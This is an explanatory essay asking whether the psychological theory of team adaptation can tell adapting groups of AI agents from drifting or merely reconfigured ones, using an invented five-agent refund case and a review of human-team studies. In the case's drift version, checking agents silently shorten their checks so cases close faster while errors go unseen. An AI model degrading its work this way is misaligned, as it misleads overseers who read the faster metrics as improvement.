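# Team adaptation in groups of AI agents: telling adaptation from drift and reconfiguration

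## What is being asked of a group of AI agents?

Team adaptation is a term from organisational psychology, the study of how people behave at work. Burke and colleagues (2006) defined it for human teams as a change in team performance, in response to a noticeable cue, that leads to a useful outcome for the whole team. Since then, software companies have begun to run groups of AI programs that split a job among themselves, exchange messages and work for hours or weeks without a person directing each step. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a run in which 1,000 such programs produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours.

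Groups of AI agents can change their behaviour as they run. Some of this change may be adaptation in the psychologists' sense. Some may be drift, a cumulative change in behaviour that did not result from assessing a changed demand. Some is reconfiguration, a change in roles, membership, tools or communication links, whatever its cause and whether or not it helps. The question is whether a definition made for people can be used to distinguish an AI group that adapts from one that drifts or has only been reconfigured.

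### What makes a team

*Embracing Complexity* (Mathieu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2019), a review of a decade of research on team effectiveness, uses Kozlowski and Ilgen's seven-part definition of a team. By this definition, people at work are a team only if two or more of them interact, share at least one goal, and come together for tasks that matter to an organisation. They must also depend on one another for their workflow, goals and outcomes, hold different roles, and belong to a larger organisation with its own boundaries and surroundings.

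The common goal and the members' dependence on one another matter most. Benishek and Lazzara (2019) point out in *Teams in a New Era* that individuals without a shared objective would have no reason to collaborate and would just pursue separate work. They also describe four degrees of dependence. Dependence is pooled when, for example, contributors to an edited textbook each write a chapter without consulting the others, and the book is the sum of the chapters. It is sequential on an assembly line, where one worker has to finish before the next can start, and reciprocal when two co-authors pass a manuscript back and forth. At the far end, the members of a design group diagnose and solve a problem jointly, and Benishek and Lazzara reserve the name "team interdependence" for that. The closer a group is to this end, the more it deserves to be called a team, although its position can change during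 a single project.

The same scale fits groups of AI programs. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 programs searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. They shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, but one program missing a flaw did not damage the others' work, so the task was close to the textbook with separate chapters. In another experiment, the programs had to build a computer game together, and each program's code had to fit with the others'. Anthropic reports that coordination gets much harder once programs depend on one another in this way.

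Members of a group can also depend heavily on one another without having a common goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) studied simulated users who each delegated to their own AI program, while the programs shared a resource, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four environments, the group fared worse than when a single program served everybody. The separate programs have to deal with one another, but they are not a team in the sense used here because each works for its own user.

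A group can be a team without strictly stable membership. Some researchers separate "real" teams, with clear boundaries and fairly constant members, from "pseudo" teams that lack them. Benishek and Lazzara doubt that this division suits present-day work, because most actual teams are messy and people move in and out of them. A looser membership requirement suits groups of AI agents, where an operator can add or remove a member in seconds.

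### Agents, coordinators and shared records

A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs tools to do anything else. The model writes a request, for instance to look up an order in a database, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new text. The software repeats this loop until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on the number of turns. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists three components of an agent: a model, its tools and the instructions for how it should behave.

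Weber (2026) observes in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* that some authors call any component that answers a prompt an agent, while others require tools, planning, or some control over the order of the steps. Questions about adaptation call for a fairly strict definition, in which an agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and messages.

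An agent works from its context, the text that the model receives before it produces the next step. The context includes the instructions, the task, and accumulated messages and tool results. According to Anthropic, agents differ from one another only in their context, surrounding software and underlying model. Five agents that run on the same model with the same software and tools therefore differ only in their contexts. Saying that an agent "notices" something means that the information entered its context and affected what it did next.

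Developers arrange agents in two main ways. In the first, a coordinator, which is an agent or an ordinary program, assigns work to the others. In OpenAI's guide, for example, a manager agent receives a request for three translations and calls a Spanish, a French and an Italian agent in turn. In the second, the agents are peers, and one may hand a case to another with the right specialty. In the example in OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs*, a refund agent takes over the conversation with the customer after a handoff, whereas a manager would have kept it. Peers can also divide a task among themselves by voting, by auction or by posting to a common board. Based on published case studies from one development platform, Weber reports that designs with central control dominated in 2025.

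The Fermat run also had a coordinator, a single lead agent with 999 helpers. The developers told the lead to split the problem and hand out the parts. They told the helpers to expect work from the lead, and to ask if a task was unclear. They gave the group no other guidance on how to organise itself.

Whoever assigns the work, the agents need a way to learn what the others have found. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) uses the term "local topology" for an arrangement in which each agent has only a private memory and can share knowledge only by message. At the other extreme, all agents use one common store. The paper's hybrid design keeps each agent's record of its own experiences private but pools procedures, so that one agent can reuse a method another worked out. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) sorts existing systems in much the same way and notes that a common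 store has the practical advantage of letting agents use one another's intermediate results without sending many messages.

A shared record is a written store that all agents in a group can read. It may be as simple as a notes file. In the Fermat run it was a database in which agents claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. The project's history suggests that how well agents work together can depend heavily on such a record. Martin writes that in an earlier attempt at the same proof, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. A platform with a shared graph, which linked each statement to the smaller statements it depended on, solved the problem.

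In *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*, Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues (2026) built a more formal version for teams of five. Each point in their graph is a subtask, marked with its status and the name of any agent that has taken it on. Each arrow means one subtask has to wait for another. Agents can add subtasks as they discover them. But a worker normally receives only the descriptions of its own subtask and those immediately before it, and the lead sees the graph without the full history of what each worker did. So a group can keep a common record without any one member knowing everything about the work.

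Human teams also rely on shared mental models, the psychologists' term for similar or compatible knowledge held by team members. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* describes this as knowledge of the equipment, the task, the teammates and their interactions. According to *Teamwork on Patrol*, Cannon-Bowers and Salas proposed the idea because people who must adapt together under stress need to predict what their teammates will do and need.

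### Five agents that process refunds

An invented case will help keep the distinctions clear. It involves refund approval in customer service, which OpenAI gives as an example of work that suits agents.

An online shop has five agents that handle refunds. A coordinator receives customers' requests and assigns them. Two agents check claims against the order history and the shop's refund policy. A fourth sends approved refunds to the payment provider, the outside company that moves the money, and a fifth writes to the customers and closes the cases. Each agent has a private context, but all five can read and add to a notes file, which is their shared record. Their common goal is to refund the right amount to every customer with a valid claim and nothing to anyone else.

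Then the payment provider begins to reject refunds above 500 euros. It doesn't announce the change, and its system still returns "received" for every instruction. The agents could find out, because a status field switches to "declined" the next day and a few customers write in again to ask where their money is, but no agent has had a reason to read that field.

In version A, an operator (the person at the shop who looks after the system) sees the complaints and works out what has happened. The operator pushes new routing rules that send every refund above 500 euros to a second provider. The agents follow the rules from that afternoon on, and the large refunds arrive again.

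Version B has no rejections. The provider's behavior, the shop's policy and the mix of claims all stay the same, but the two checking agents gradually shorten their checks without being told to. At the start they compare each claim with the order, the delivery record and the customer's earlier refunds. Six weeks later they mostly compare it only with the order. Perhaps they copy the style of recent entries in the notes file, so each slightly shorter entry becomes the example for the next.

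In version C the rejections happen as in version A, but no operator steps in. The agent that writes to customers records in the notes file that three people say their money has not come. The payment agent looks up the three cases and finds "declined" in the status field. One of the checking agents suspects expired cards, goes through the other recent refunds, and finds that every rejected payment was above 500 euros and that smaller ones to the same cards went through. The agents settle on a limit at the provider as the cause. The coordinator then redivides the work so that one checking agent takes over all large refunds and pays them by bank transfer, which the shop already permits, while the other handles the rest. The group also adds a new check to the notes file, to confirm one day after each payment that the money has left. Two months later the provider starts to reject refunds to one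 type of card, and the agents find the problem in a day, compared with nine days for the first one.

Suppose an analyst who knows none of this receives the logs from the month before and the month after. In versions A and C, the large refunds take a new route after the change, and in version C the agents also divide the work differently. In version B, the agents make fewer lookups and close cases sooner. A statistical comparison of behaviour would detect a change in all three groups, but it would not show which group had adapted.

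Adding results to the comparison doesn't fully separate the three versions, because large refunds reach customers again in both A and C. Version B may even look best for a while, because its cases close faster and wrongly paid claims take time to surface. Research on human teams faces a related difficulty. Benishek and Lazzara warn that when a team's goals change, a shift in how its members work together may be a natural reaction to the new goals rather than a sign that the team has learned. To tell the three versions apart, the analyst would have to know how each change came about and what remained of it afterwards. Six conditions, later derived from the 2006 definition, require this kind of evidence.

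The distinction matters to the shop because the provider's limit will not be the last surprise. In version A, the operator's rules deal only with refunds above 500 euros, so when something else changes, the shop will again depend on a person to spot the trouble and write another rule. That can work well as long as the person is there. In version B, the group has fewer checks that could reveal a new problem. Only version C gives the shop reason to expect a sound response to the next surprise, because the agents have already traced a problem to its cause, reorganised around it, and done better the second time. This evidence is limited, since there were only two episodes and the second was much like the first.

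Confusing these versions could cost the shop money. If it mistakes version A for version C, it may decide that it no longer needs the operator and remove the only part of the system that had worked out what was wrong. If it mistakes version B for version C, it will probably take the faster closing times as proof that the agents have learned and trust them with larger sums, just as their checks are becoming less thorough.

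## What does the recursive-cycle definition require?

*Understanding team adaptation* (Burke, Stagl, Salas, Pierce and Kendall, 2006) sets out a theory that draws on research into cognition, human factors and organisations. It defines team adaptation as a result and adaptive team performance as the process that leads to it. Researchers have confused the two terms.

### The result and the process

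Randall, Resick and DeChurch quote the full definition of team adaptation in *Building Team Adaptive Capacity*. It includes another sentence besides the one already given, under which a team may adapt by inventing new structures, capacities or ways of acting and thinking, or by modifying the ones it has.

Under this definition, a team has adapted only if the outcome is useful. If a sales team notices that orders are falling, makes a new plan, carries it out well and loses even more orders, it has not adapted, however sensible each step was. The outcome must also benefit the entire team. If one clerk clears her queue by passing the hard cases to a colleague, her figures improve but the team gains nothing.

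However, this definition does not specify who has to respond to the cue. On its own, it fits version A of the refund shop, where a cue led to better performance but the operator did all the assessing. Ruling out that case also requires the definition of the process.

Adaptive team performance is the recursive cycle in which members assess their situation, plan, act and learn. In the wording quoted in *Adaptive Team Performance* (Bedwell, 2019), they change "cognitive or behavioral goal-directed actions or structures to meet expected or unexpected demands". Burke and colleagues call the process emergent, meaning it builds up from what individual members do and think. *Facilitating Adaptive Team Performance* (Bedwell, 2012) explains that an emergent whole is greater than, or different in kind from, the sum of its parts. On this view, five people who each adjust separately are not yet an adaptive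 team.

*Team Adaptation Process* (Georganta, 2018) and *The Four-Phase Team Adaptation Process* (Georganta, Kugler and colleagues, 2021) both use the definition of the result as if it defined the process. A similar shortcut has affected how researchers measure adaptation. Georganta points out that in many experiments nobody observed the process. The experimenters changed the task, saw that some teams still performed well, and assumed that those teams had adapted. Practice or luck could have produced the same scores. Burke and colleagues had warned in 2006 that future studies would above all need adequate measures.

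### The four phases

The phases are easiest to follow with people, so suppose that five clerks replace the shop's five agents in version C. The clerks bring with them the starting conditions in the 2006 model, which Abrantes (2017) lists in *Team improvised adaptation*. These include knowledge of the task and of one's colleagues, openness to new experience, and the freedom to decide how to organise the work.

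The team also has three shared states, which are properties of the team rather than things it does. They are shared mental models, team situation awareness (a common understanding of what is going on at a given moment), and psychological safety (the members' shared belief that they can take a personal risk in front of the others, such as admitting a mistake). The phases update these states as the team works.

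**Situation assessment** starts from raw cues, such as a discrepancy or an unexpected failure. In Abrantes's account, at least one member looks for signs that the team's goal is at risk, works out what they mean and tells the others. For example, the clerk who writes to customers notices three complaints, and the payment clerk looks up the cases and finds "declined". If these two told no one else, the phase would be incomplete, even though they both understood the problem. The phase produces a shared understanding of the problem, so it updates both the team's shared mental models and its situation awareness.

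In **plan formulation**, the team uses that picture to set objectives, decide what comes first and settle who will do what. Psychological safety matters a good deal here. If a senior clerk blames expired cards, a junior colleague who suspects a limit at the provider has to be willing to say so. The team ends up with a plan and revised mental models, since everyone now needs to know that one clerk handles all the large refunds and pays them by bank transfer.

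**Plan execution** takes in the plan and produces the change in performance, along with new information about whether the plan works. Burke and colleagues describe it as a set of individual and team processes that run "dynamically, simultaneously, and recursively" (quoted by Georganta and colleagues). The clerks coordinate, keep one another informed and watch for signs of overload. When the clerk who makes the transfers falls behind, another takes over some of the cases, which psychologists call backup behaviour. A leader helps to coordinate this work. The mental models and situation awareness change again as the work proceeds. Psychological safety can change too, because a clerk who asked for help and got it will find it easier to ask next time.

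**Team learning** begins with the results, including errors and surprises. The clerks discuss why it took nine days for anyone to understand the problem, and realise that no one had been checking whether the money left. They add a check one day after each payment. Georganta and colleagues describe learning as a change in the team's knowledge that guides its later behaviour. A good discussion that everyone forgets by the following week would not meet this standard.

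### What makes the cycle recursive

The cycle in the 2006 model is recursive in a stronger sense than repetition, because feedback from one round changes the team that enters the next. In a later version of the model, Georganta describes how the lessons from one episode influence the way the team assesses its situation in the following one. A thermostat lacks this link. It repeatedly measures the temperature, compares it with a setting and switches the heating on or off, but no round changes how it measures or decides.

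The shared states carry some of this influence, since each is a product of one phase and an input to another. Marks, Mathieu and Zaccaro (2001), whose work Abrantes also uses, similarly treated teamwork as a series of episodes, with periods of planning and evaluation between periods of action. The outcome of each episode becomes a starting condition of the next.

A single disruption therefore can't provide all the evidence. It can show that a team adapted in the sense of the result, but showing recursion requires another disruption that the team handles differently because of what happened before. In the shop, that evidence is the second provider problem, which took a day to find instead of nine, though we would still want to know that the new check made the difference. Whether real teams go through the four phases in this order is a separate, empirical question.

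### A strict and a loose reading

The definition that Bedwell quotes is broader than a common summary of the theory, which says that team members update their shared understanding to meet unexpected demands. In the quoted definition, the change may be cognitive or behavioural, so a team can qualify by acting differently without changing how it thinks. The demand may be expected or unexpected, so a foreseen rush counts as well as a shock. It also seems that not everyone has to take part. In Abrantes's account, one member is enough to start the search for cues, and *The skills that help employees adapt* describes the theory as one of actions by individuals and pairs. On the loosest reading, then, the definition is met when one member changes what it does in response to something foreseen and the whole team benefits.

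A load balancer, a simple program that distributes incoming work so that no machine gets too much, shows how broad this reading is. One could coordinate the refund group of AI agents by sending each new claim to the checking agent with the shorter queue. Every Monday the claims triple. One checker happens to draw several long cases, its queue grows, and the program sends new claims to the other until the queues are level. Customers wait no longer than usual.

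There was a cue (the length of the queue), one member changed its behaviour, the demand was expected, and the whole group was better off. On the loose reading, this is adaptation. Whether the member's actions were "goal-directed" depends on what counts as having a goal. A program with a single rule may have none of its own, but whoever wrote the rule certainly had a purpose for it.

The strict reading excludes the load balancer because nobody's shared understanding changed and the demand was expected. The four phases also exclude it, because the program measures the queues but doesn't determine why one of them is long. It also learns nothing, so it won't respond any sooner or better next Monday.

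If the program has a memory, it can record the queues each week and start to spread claims differently on Sunday night, before the rush. Its later behaviour then depends on earlier episodes, which is at least a crude form of learning. The strict reading still excludes it, because only the program's own settings have changed and the other members have learned nothing. It is much less clear that the four phases exclude it.

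The strict reading also has drawbacks. A hospital ward that smoothly reassigns its nurses for a forecast heatwave would not count as adapting. Neither would a team in which one member quietly takes over an exhausted colleague's work, even though the 2006 model includes backup behaviour in plan execution.

Published studies of team adaptation differ on whether they include responses to predicted events. Randall and colleagues studied changes of strategy in response to unanticipated events. *Event Characteristics and Team Adaptation in Extreme Contexts* reviews field research that includes work on Antarctic teams adjusting to both predicted and unpredicted changes in their missions.

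Burke and colleagues argued that adaptive team performance "is not possible" unless members hold similar mental models, because people who interpret their surroundings differently will struggle to coordinate (quoted in Randall and colleagues). This supports the strict reading. But it is a claim about what a team needs in order to adapt, and it could be false without any change to the definition. A group of agents that coordinated well without similar mental models would be a counterexample to the claim and could still meet the definition.

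Team members can have similar mental models that are wrong, so Randall and colleagues treat similarity and accuracy as separate properties. If five clerks all wrongly believe that expired cards are to blame, their models are very similar, and they will coordinate well on the wrong solution.

The loose reading is too weak a test for AI groups, since almost any software with a feedback rule would pass. The strict reading could exclude a group just because its members don't share knowledge the way people do. It is better to look at the phases and ask whether the group worked out what a cue meant, and whether the episode changed how it handles the next one.

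### Rival accounts

Psychologists have not settled on the 2006 vocabulary. Baard, Rench and Kozlowski (2014) sorted the many uses of the word "adaptation" into four approaches, which Georganta summarises. Some researchers treat adaptation as a type of performance with several dimensions, such as handling emergencies or learning new procedures. Others treat it as a fairly stable trait that people have to different degrees, or as the change in performance between a routine task and a novel one. The 2006 theory takes the fourth approach, which treats adaptation as a process and describes a cycle that unfolds over time. Calling a team "adaptive" could mean any of the four, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

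An experiment by Bedwell shows why a rising score is weak evidence of adaptation without a baseline. Sixty student teams worked through an emergency-room simulation in two rounds and, after each, had five minutes to sort patients by urgency. Between the rounds, some teams lost a member or exchanged one. Adaptive performance was measured as the second score minus the first. The largest average gain, 1.87 points, was in the three-person control teams, which had no change of membership to adapt to. Their gain probably reflects practice, but it is useful as a baseline for the other teams.

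Maynard, Kennedy and Sommer (2015) disagree with Burke and colleagues about what "team adaptation" should mean. As Abrantes explains, they distinguish between a team's adaptability (its capacity to change), the process of adjustment, and the outcomes of that process, and they use "team adaptation" for the process. The sales team that replanned and lost more orders has adapted by their definition, though with a bad outcome, but not by Burke and colleagues' definition.

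Maynard and colleagues have good reason to leave success out of the definition. If it were included, adaptation would help by definition, and nobody could ask whether it does. A neutral term lets researchers study teams that respond to a disruption and make matters worse. But telling an AI group that adapts from one that drifts requires some criterion of benefit, and the 2006 definition at least makes that criterion explicit. A reader who moves between the two literatures has to check which meaning each author intends.

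Rosen and colleagues, in *Managing Adaptive Performance in Teams* (2011), kept the four phases but divided each into more specific processes, partly to help with measurement. They also added mutual trust and motivation to the shared states. In the version that Abrantes reproduces, plan formulation includes making contingency plans and preventing conflicts, and learning includes reviewing events, diagnosing strengths and weaknesses, and summarising the lessons. An observer can look for these activities more easily than for "learning" in general. The longer list also makes it harder for something like a load balancer to meet the definition on a technicality.

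A simpler scheme has four stages: the team recognises a change, reframes its understanding of the situation, responds by altering its behaviour, and reflects on how the response went. ISHN's *Riding the waves of change in the workplace* credits the scheme to Sarah Frick, Keaton Fletcher, Philip Ramsay and Wendy Bedwell, who built it from several earlier theories. According to Benishek and Lazzara, it can also be used to locate failures, since a team can go wrong at each stage. The clerks might recognise that money is missing but fail to reframe the problem, go on blaming expired cards, and respond by asking customers for new card details. The scheme's main advantage here is that it treats reframing as a separate stage. The basic load balancer recognises and responds to changes but doesn't reframe or reflect.

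These accounts all describe one general sequence for every kind of disturbance. *A Stimulus-Based Model of the Team Adaptation Process* (2024) objects that this lumps together demands that call for different responses. It proposes instead that the team first detects the stimulus, judges how urgent it is and estimates how long it will last. The response, the resulting performance and the learning follow.

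An earlier review, *Team Adaptation in Context* (2017), argued that novel environments and downsizing, for instance, are different kinds of demand. According to Abrantes, the review separated internal changes, such as a lost member, from changes in the task environment, and temporary changes from lasting ones. The refund case shows why the second distinction matters. Waiting and retrying a declined payment is the best response if the provider's system is down for two hours, but it is useless if the provider has introduced a permanent limit. A team that reorganised during the two-hour fault would have detected the cue correctly but responded badly, because it misjudged how long the fault would last.

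Time pressure is another difficulty for the four phases, because they separate planning from execution. Abrantes argues that a team with very little time may have to design its response while carrying it out, and calls this improvised adaptation. Its counterpart is pre-emptive adaptation, which the thesis's Portuguese abstract calls "prepared". Pre-emptive adaptation fits the phrase "expected or unexpected demands" well, since a team can only prepare for what it has foreseen.

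Improvisation can also leave out the learning phase. A solution found in a hurry often serves only the case at hand, and Abrantes notes that it does not always leave the team with new knowledge. A team can therefore improvise a useful outcome, which satisfies the definition of the result, and be no better prepared the next time. An analyst reading such a team's logs might find no separate plan, only a series of actions that became more coherent as the members went along.

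## Do human teams adapt in the way the definition says?

Psychologists have tested the 2006 theory in two main ways. Some compare how well a team performs before and after a change. Others watch or question the members to find out whether they assessed, planned, acted and learned. Few studies have combined the two methods, and the ones that have only partly support the theory.

### Scoring the drop and the recovery

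Many experiments use a design that Lang and Bliese described in 2009. People practise a new and complex task until they have some mastery of it, and then the experimenters change it. Santos, Uitdewilligen and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of a Concept Mapping Intervention on Shared Cognition*, divide what follows into two phases. Transition adaptation concerns the drop in performance immediately after the change, and a smaller drop is better. Reacquisition adaptation concerns how fast performance then recovers. A team can do well on one and badly on the other. If new standards disrupt two production teams, the one that loses more output at first may also find better routines sooner.

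The discontinuous growth model puts numbers on both. It fits a line to a team's scores before the change, then lets the line jump and take a new slope. In its simplest form:

score = a + b·T + c·A + d·R + error

T counts the trials up to the change and then stays constant. A is 0 before the change and 1 after it. R is 0 through the first trial after the change, then counts 1, 2, 3 and so on. With this coding, a is the starting level and b is the rate of improvement before the change. The jump at the change, c, is usually negative and measures transition adaptation. The slope after the change, d, measures reacquisition adaptation.

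Suppose an online shop has two offices of refund clerks, each scored on the percentage of cases it settles correctly within a day. Both offices start at 60 in week 0 and gain two points a week, reaching 70 in week 5. Then the payment provider changes its rules. The north office falls to 50 in week 6 and gains five points a week after that. The south office falls only to 62 but then gains just one point a week. The south office has better transition adaptation (c is −8, compared with −20 for the north), while the north office has better reacquisition adaptation (d is 5, compared with 1 for the south). Both score 65 in week 9, so a researcher who tested them only then would find no difference.

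Some researchers let T keep increasing after the change, so that c measures the shortfall from where the team would have been on its old trend, and d measures the difference between the new slope and the old one. For the north office, c is then −22 and d is 3. For the south office, c is −10 and d is −1. The south office's d is negative because it is recovering more slowly than it was improving before the change. Since the same data can give different figures under the two versions, a reader comparing two studies has to know which version each used.

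With many teams, the model gives each its own values of a, b, c and d. Researchers can then ask whether some property of the teams predicts those values. To find out whether a training exercise speeds up recovery, for instance, they would write each team's slope as

d = g + h·M + team-specific remainder

where M is 1 for teams that did the exercise and 0 for the others. The number of interest is h, the average gain in recovery speed that goes with the exercise.

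The model was first used for individuals, but it also fits teams. In one experiment, 20 teams were working on a dynamic task when part of their simulated system suddenly broke down. Their performance dropped and then gradually recovered, as in the model.

A good fit does not show what produced the curve. An operator's new routing rules, as in version A of the refund shop, can also produce a small drop and a steep recovery. A comparison group that practises for just as long without a change helps rule out practice as the cause, but only a record of what the members did can show who solved the problem.

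Such records are rare, so many studies rely on the later scores alone. In *Shedding Light on Team Adaptation* (2023), Georganta, Stracke and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies that had examined more than one of the theory's four phases, one of student engineers and one of people playing a business game.

### Do teams go through the phases in order?

In a field study that Georganta and colleagues published in 2021, 23 teams of student engineers spent eight weeks developing a new recycling product and filled in questionnaires in the second, fifth and eighth weeks. The researchers measured each phase by asking about one activity. Scanning the surroundings represented situation assessment, reviewing aims and methods represented plan formulation, coordination represented plan execution, and seeking information and testing assumptions represented team learning.

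Teams that reported more of one phase also tended to report more of the others. Planning linked assessment to execution, as the theory predicts. Once the researchers took planning into account, the direct association between assessment and execution fell from 0.20 to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. But learning was also linked to the earlier phases, which suggests that teams learn throughout an episode and not only when they look back on it at the end. The link from execution to learning is the least certain, because the paper reports it as 0.11 and significant in one sentence and as 0.38 and not significant in another.

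This is fairly weak evidence about the order of the phases. In each round, members answered the questions on all four phases at one sitting, and the researchers pooled the three rounds instead of tracing changes between them. Such data can show that planning correlates with both assessment and execution, but not which happened first. The teams also had little to adapt to. When they were asked how many incidents had led to a change in the team during the previous two weeks, their answers averaged between 1.5 and 1.9 on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot).

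To see the order of the phases, someone has to watch the teams at work. For her 2018 dissertation, Georganta developed behavioural rating scales for observers. An observer compares what a team does with written examples and scores it from 1 to 5 on each phase. To create the examples, two raters watched recordings of six teams and wrote down 82 instances of good, middling and poor behaviour. Five experts then sorted these by phase, and Georganta dropped the ones they disagreed about. The final scales have 12 examples for each phase. On the learning scale, a team scores lowest if its members repeat a failed strategy without recognising that it failed, and in the middle if they are only partly aware of their mistakes.

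The recordings came from an experiment with 72 teams of four, most of them students, who played a board game about a spaceship under attack. Destroying the attacker took at least three one-minute rounds, and a team had up to seven. A team scored 4 if it finished in three rounds, one point less for each extra round, and 0 if it needed all seven or failed. After a trial game, each team played four missions. For half the teams, each of the first three missions brought a different surprise: fewer resources, the loss of team members, or guns that worked in a new way. The other half played the standard game in those missions. In the fourth mission, all teams met a stronger attacker.

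Much of the evidence comes from these teams. Six of them supplied the examples for the rating scales, and the other 66 were used to validate the scales. Georganta used the teams again in two later chapters of the dissertation, and they also make up the first of the two experiments published in 2023. Because these results all come from the same set of teams, they should count as one experiment.

For one of those chapters, two raters used the transcripts and recordings of the fourth mission to sort what the members said and did into the four phases. They left out two teams because of poor sound. The table shows how many times each phase followed another in the remaining 70 teams, according to Georganta.

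| Phase | Followed by assessment | Followed by planning | Followed by execution | Followed by learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation assessment | – | 355 | 63 | 51 |
| Plan formulation | 293 | – | 305 | 85 |
| Plan execution | 102 | 210 | – | 33 |
| Team learning | 48 | 84 | 33 | – |

Only the first step of the theory's sequence stands out clearly. Assessment led to planning about three times out of four. Planning led back to assessment almost as often as it led to execution, and execution led to learning in fewer than one case in ten. Many teams seem to have gone back and forth between assessment and planning, then acted, and then planned again. The four transitions in the theory each occurred more often than chance would predict, but so did the other eight, so this result doesn't specifically support the theory's order.

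Georganta also compared the 27 teams that had the top score with the 14 that scored lowest. The top teams did not follow the theory's sequence more often. They did more assessing and planning in the first half of the mission. After learning something, they were more likely to go directly to a new plan or action, while the lowest-scoring teams were more likely to return to assessment. Perhaps a team's performance depends less on following the sequence than on when it assesses and plans and what it does after learning something.

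### Does a better process bring better results?

The link between the quality of the 72 teams' process and their final score depends on the analysis. In 2023, Georganta and colleagues treated the four ratings as signs of a single underlying quality. Teams that were one standard deviation better at the process scored 0.30 standard deviations higher in the game (p = 0.024). If there were no real link, a link at least this strong would turn up in about 2 of every 100 such experiments, which is below the usual significance limit of 5 in 100.

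In the dissertation, Georganta multiplied the four ratings instead, reasoning that one weak phase spoils the whole process. With that measure, the link between process and performance, which was significant in the 2023 paper, had a p-value of 0.090, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The two analyses also differ on whether earlier surprises improved the process in the fourth mission. The dissertation reports that they did, with a p-value of 0.047, whereas the 2023 paper finds no significant difference, with a p-value of 0.136. These results probably mean that teams with a better process did somewhat better, but that the link is too weak to stay significant when the method changes.

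Another problem is that the ratings for the four phases were strongly correlated in the 2023 analysis (0.66 to 0.79), so a team rated highly on one phase tended to be rated highly on the others. Good teams may be good at all four phases. An observer who watches a whole mission may also form a general impression of the team and let it influence all four ratings.

The second experiment in the 2023 paper is harder to reconcile with the theory. In it, 72 new teams of three made posters to promote a smartphone for older people. Each team had 14 minutes per poster, and for six of those minutes it lost either one member or its tools and information sheets. The researchers scored each poster for creativity and for whether the team had picked the three strongest of six sales arguments.

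In this experiment, the four phases did not fit together as a single process. Learning fitted poorly with the other three, so the researchers dropped their planned analysis and treated it separately. Teams that assessed, planned and acted better made more creative posters (an effect of 0.30) but chose worse arguments (−0.40), and learning showed the same pattern. Georganta and colleagues suggest that the teams may have been able to adapt to only one of the two demands at a time. The lost members and tools also came back after six minutes, so reorganising the work may have left less time to weigh the arguments. The analysis was exploratory, so the exact figures are tentative. But the experiment does show that whether a team appears to have adapted could depend on which result the researchers measured.

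The business game gives the theory better support. In *From Planning to Performance*, Ramos-Villagrasa, Passos and García-Izquierdo (2018) studied 142 teams of employees and students in an international management competition. Each team ran a simulated company, made weekly decisions on matters such as production and finance, and tried to end with the highest share price in its group. Members rated their planning in the second week, their execution in the third and their learning in the fourth. In the fifth week, the researchers recorded each team's rank and asked members how well their team had adapted.

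Planning had almost no direct association with a team's final rank (the correlation was 0.09), but it had an indirect one. Teams that planned well tended to execute well, teams that executed well tended to analyse their errors, and teams that analysed their errors ranked higher. The path from planning to rank through execution alone was not significant. So good planning seems to have helped only teams that also learned from their errors.

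This study is stronger than the one with the student engineers because it took its measurements in sequence. But it measured each phase only once, in the order the theory gives, so it could hardly have revealed a different order. It also left out situation assessment, because all the teams received the same market information. And the market kept moving, so the teams had no single disruption to recover from.

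The same study gives a reason to doubt teams' own reports of whether they have adapted. Members' ratings of their adaptation correlated at between 0.49 and 0.67 with their ratings of planning, execution and learning, but at only 0.22 with the team's actual rank. Ramos-Villagrasa and colleagues point out that members can share a belief that their group is reacting to a changing situation without the group actually adapting.

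The 2017 meta-analysis by Christian and colleagues, *Team Adaptation in Context*, covers far more teams than any of these experiments. By Georganta's account, it found that adaptive performance was strongly and positively linked to communication, coordination, planning, learning and actions aimed at the specific disturbance. It also found that teams have more trouble with internal changes than with changes in their surroundings. This is good evidence that the parts of the cycle matter, but much weaker evidence about the cycle as a whole, because most of the underlying studies looked at one part at a time.

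### Does one adaptation prepare a team for the next?

If the cycle is recursive, a team that has adapted before should handle the next change differently, and ideally better. The spaceship experiment tested this by introducing the stronger attacker in the fourth mission, when half the teams had already dealt with three surprises and the other half with none.

The experienced teams scored about the same as the other teams in both published analyses, and both groups did worse than in the third mission. Georganta and colleagues suggest that playing the ordinary game several times may teach a team as much about working together as a series of surprises does, or that three surprises in a row may have tired the teams out. The scoring may also have hidden a benefit, because the average in the fourth mission was 3.14 out of 4, which left little room for a higher score.

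However, a result from the end of the same session suggests that teams carried something over from earlier surprises to a task that was new to everyone. In the task, their ship had crashed, and they had to agree on the seven most useful of 15 objects for survival and rank them. Georganta reports that teams that had faced surprises took 172 seconds on average, compared with 249 seconds for the rest, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

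It is harder to tell what carried over. Georganta measured how long the teams took, but not how good their choices were. Teams with a better-rated process in the fourth mission were no faster than the others, so the gain may not have come from the adaptation process. Perhaps the teams with an earlier episode had just become used to deciding under pressure. Still, the design is suited to testing recursion, because some teams had an earlier episode, the others had none, and all faced the same later demand.

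Experience can also keep a team from adapting. Santos and colleagues describe strategic persistence, the tendency to keep using a strategy that once succeeded despite evidence that it no longer does. The dissertation cites 1990 research by Gersick and Hackman on teams that rely on their existing routines without discussing whether these still apply. Such teams fail to adapt because they don't focus on the relevant information when something new happens. In the refund office, clerks would be doing this if they answered each complaint about missing money by sending the same payment again, because that always used to work.

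This failure is hard to detect from the outside while conditions are stable, because a team with a fixed routine may be faster and make fewer mistakes than one that keeps questioning its methods. The failure becomes visible only after conditions change, and even then the team may look calm and well coordinated for a while.

### How much do shared mental models explain?

Burke and colleagues argued that adaptation depends on similar mental models. If so, anything that makes the models less similar should harm adaptation and anything that improves them should help, and researchers have tried both kinds of change.

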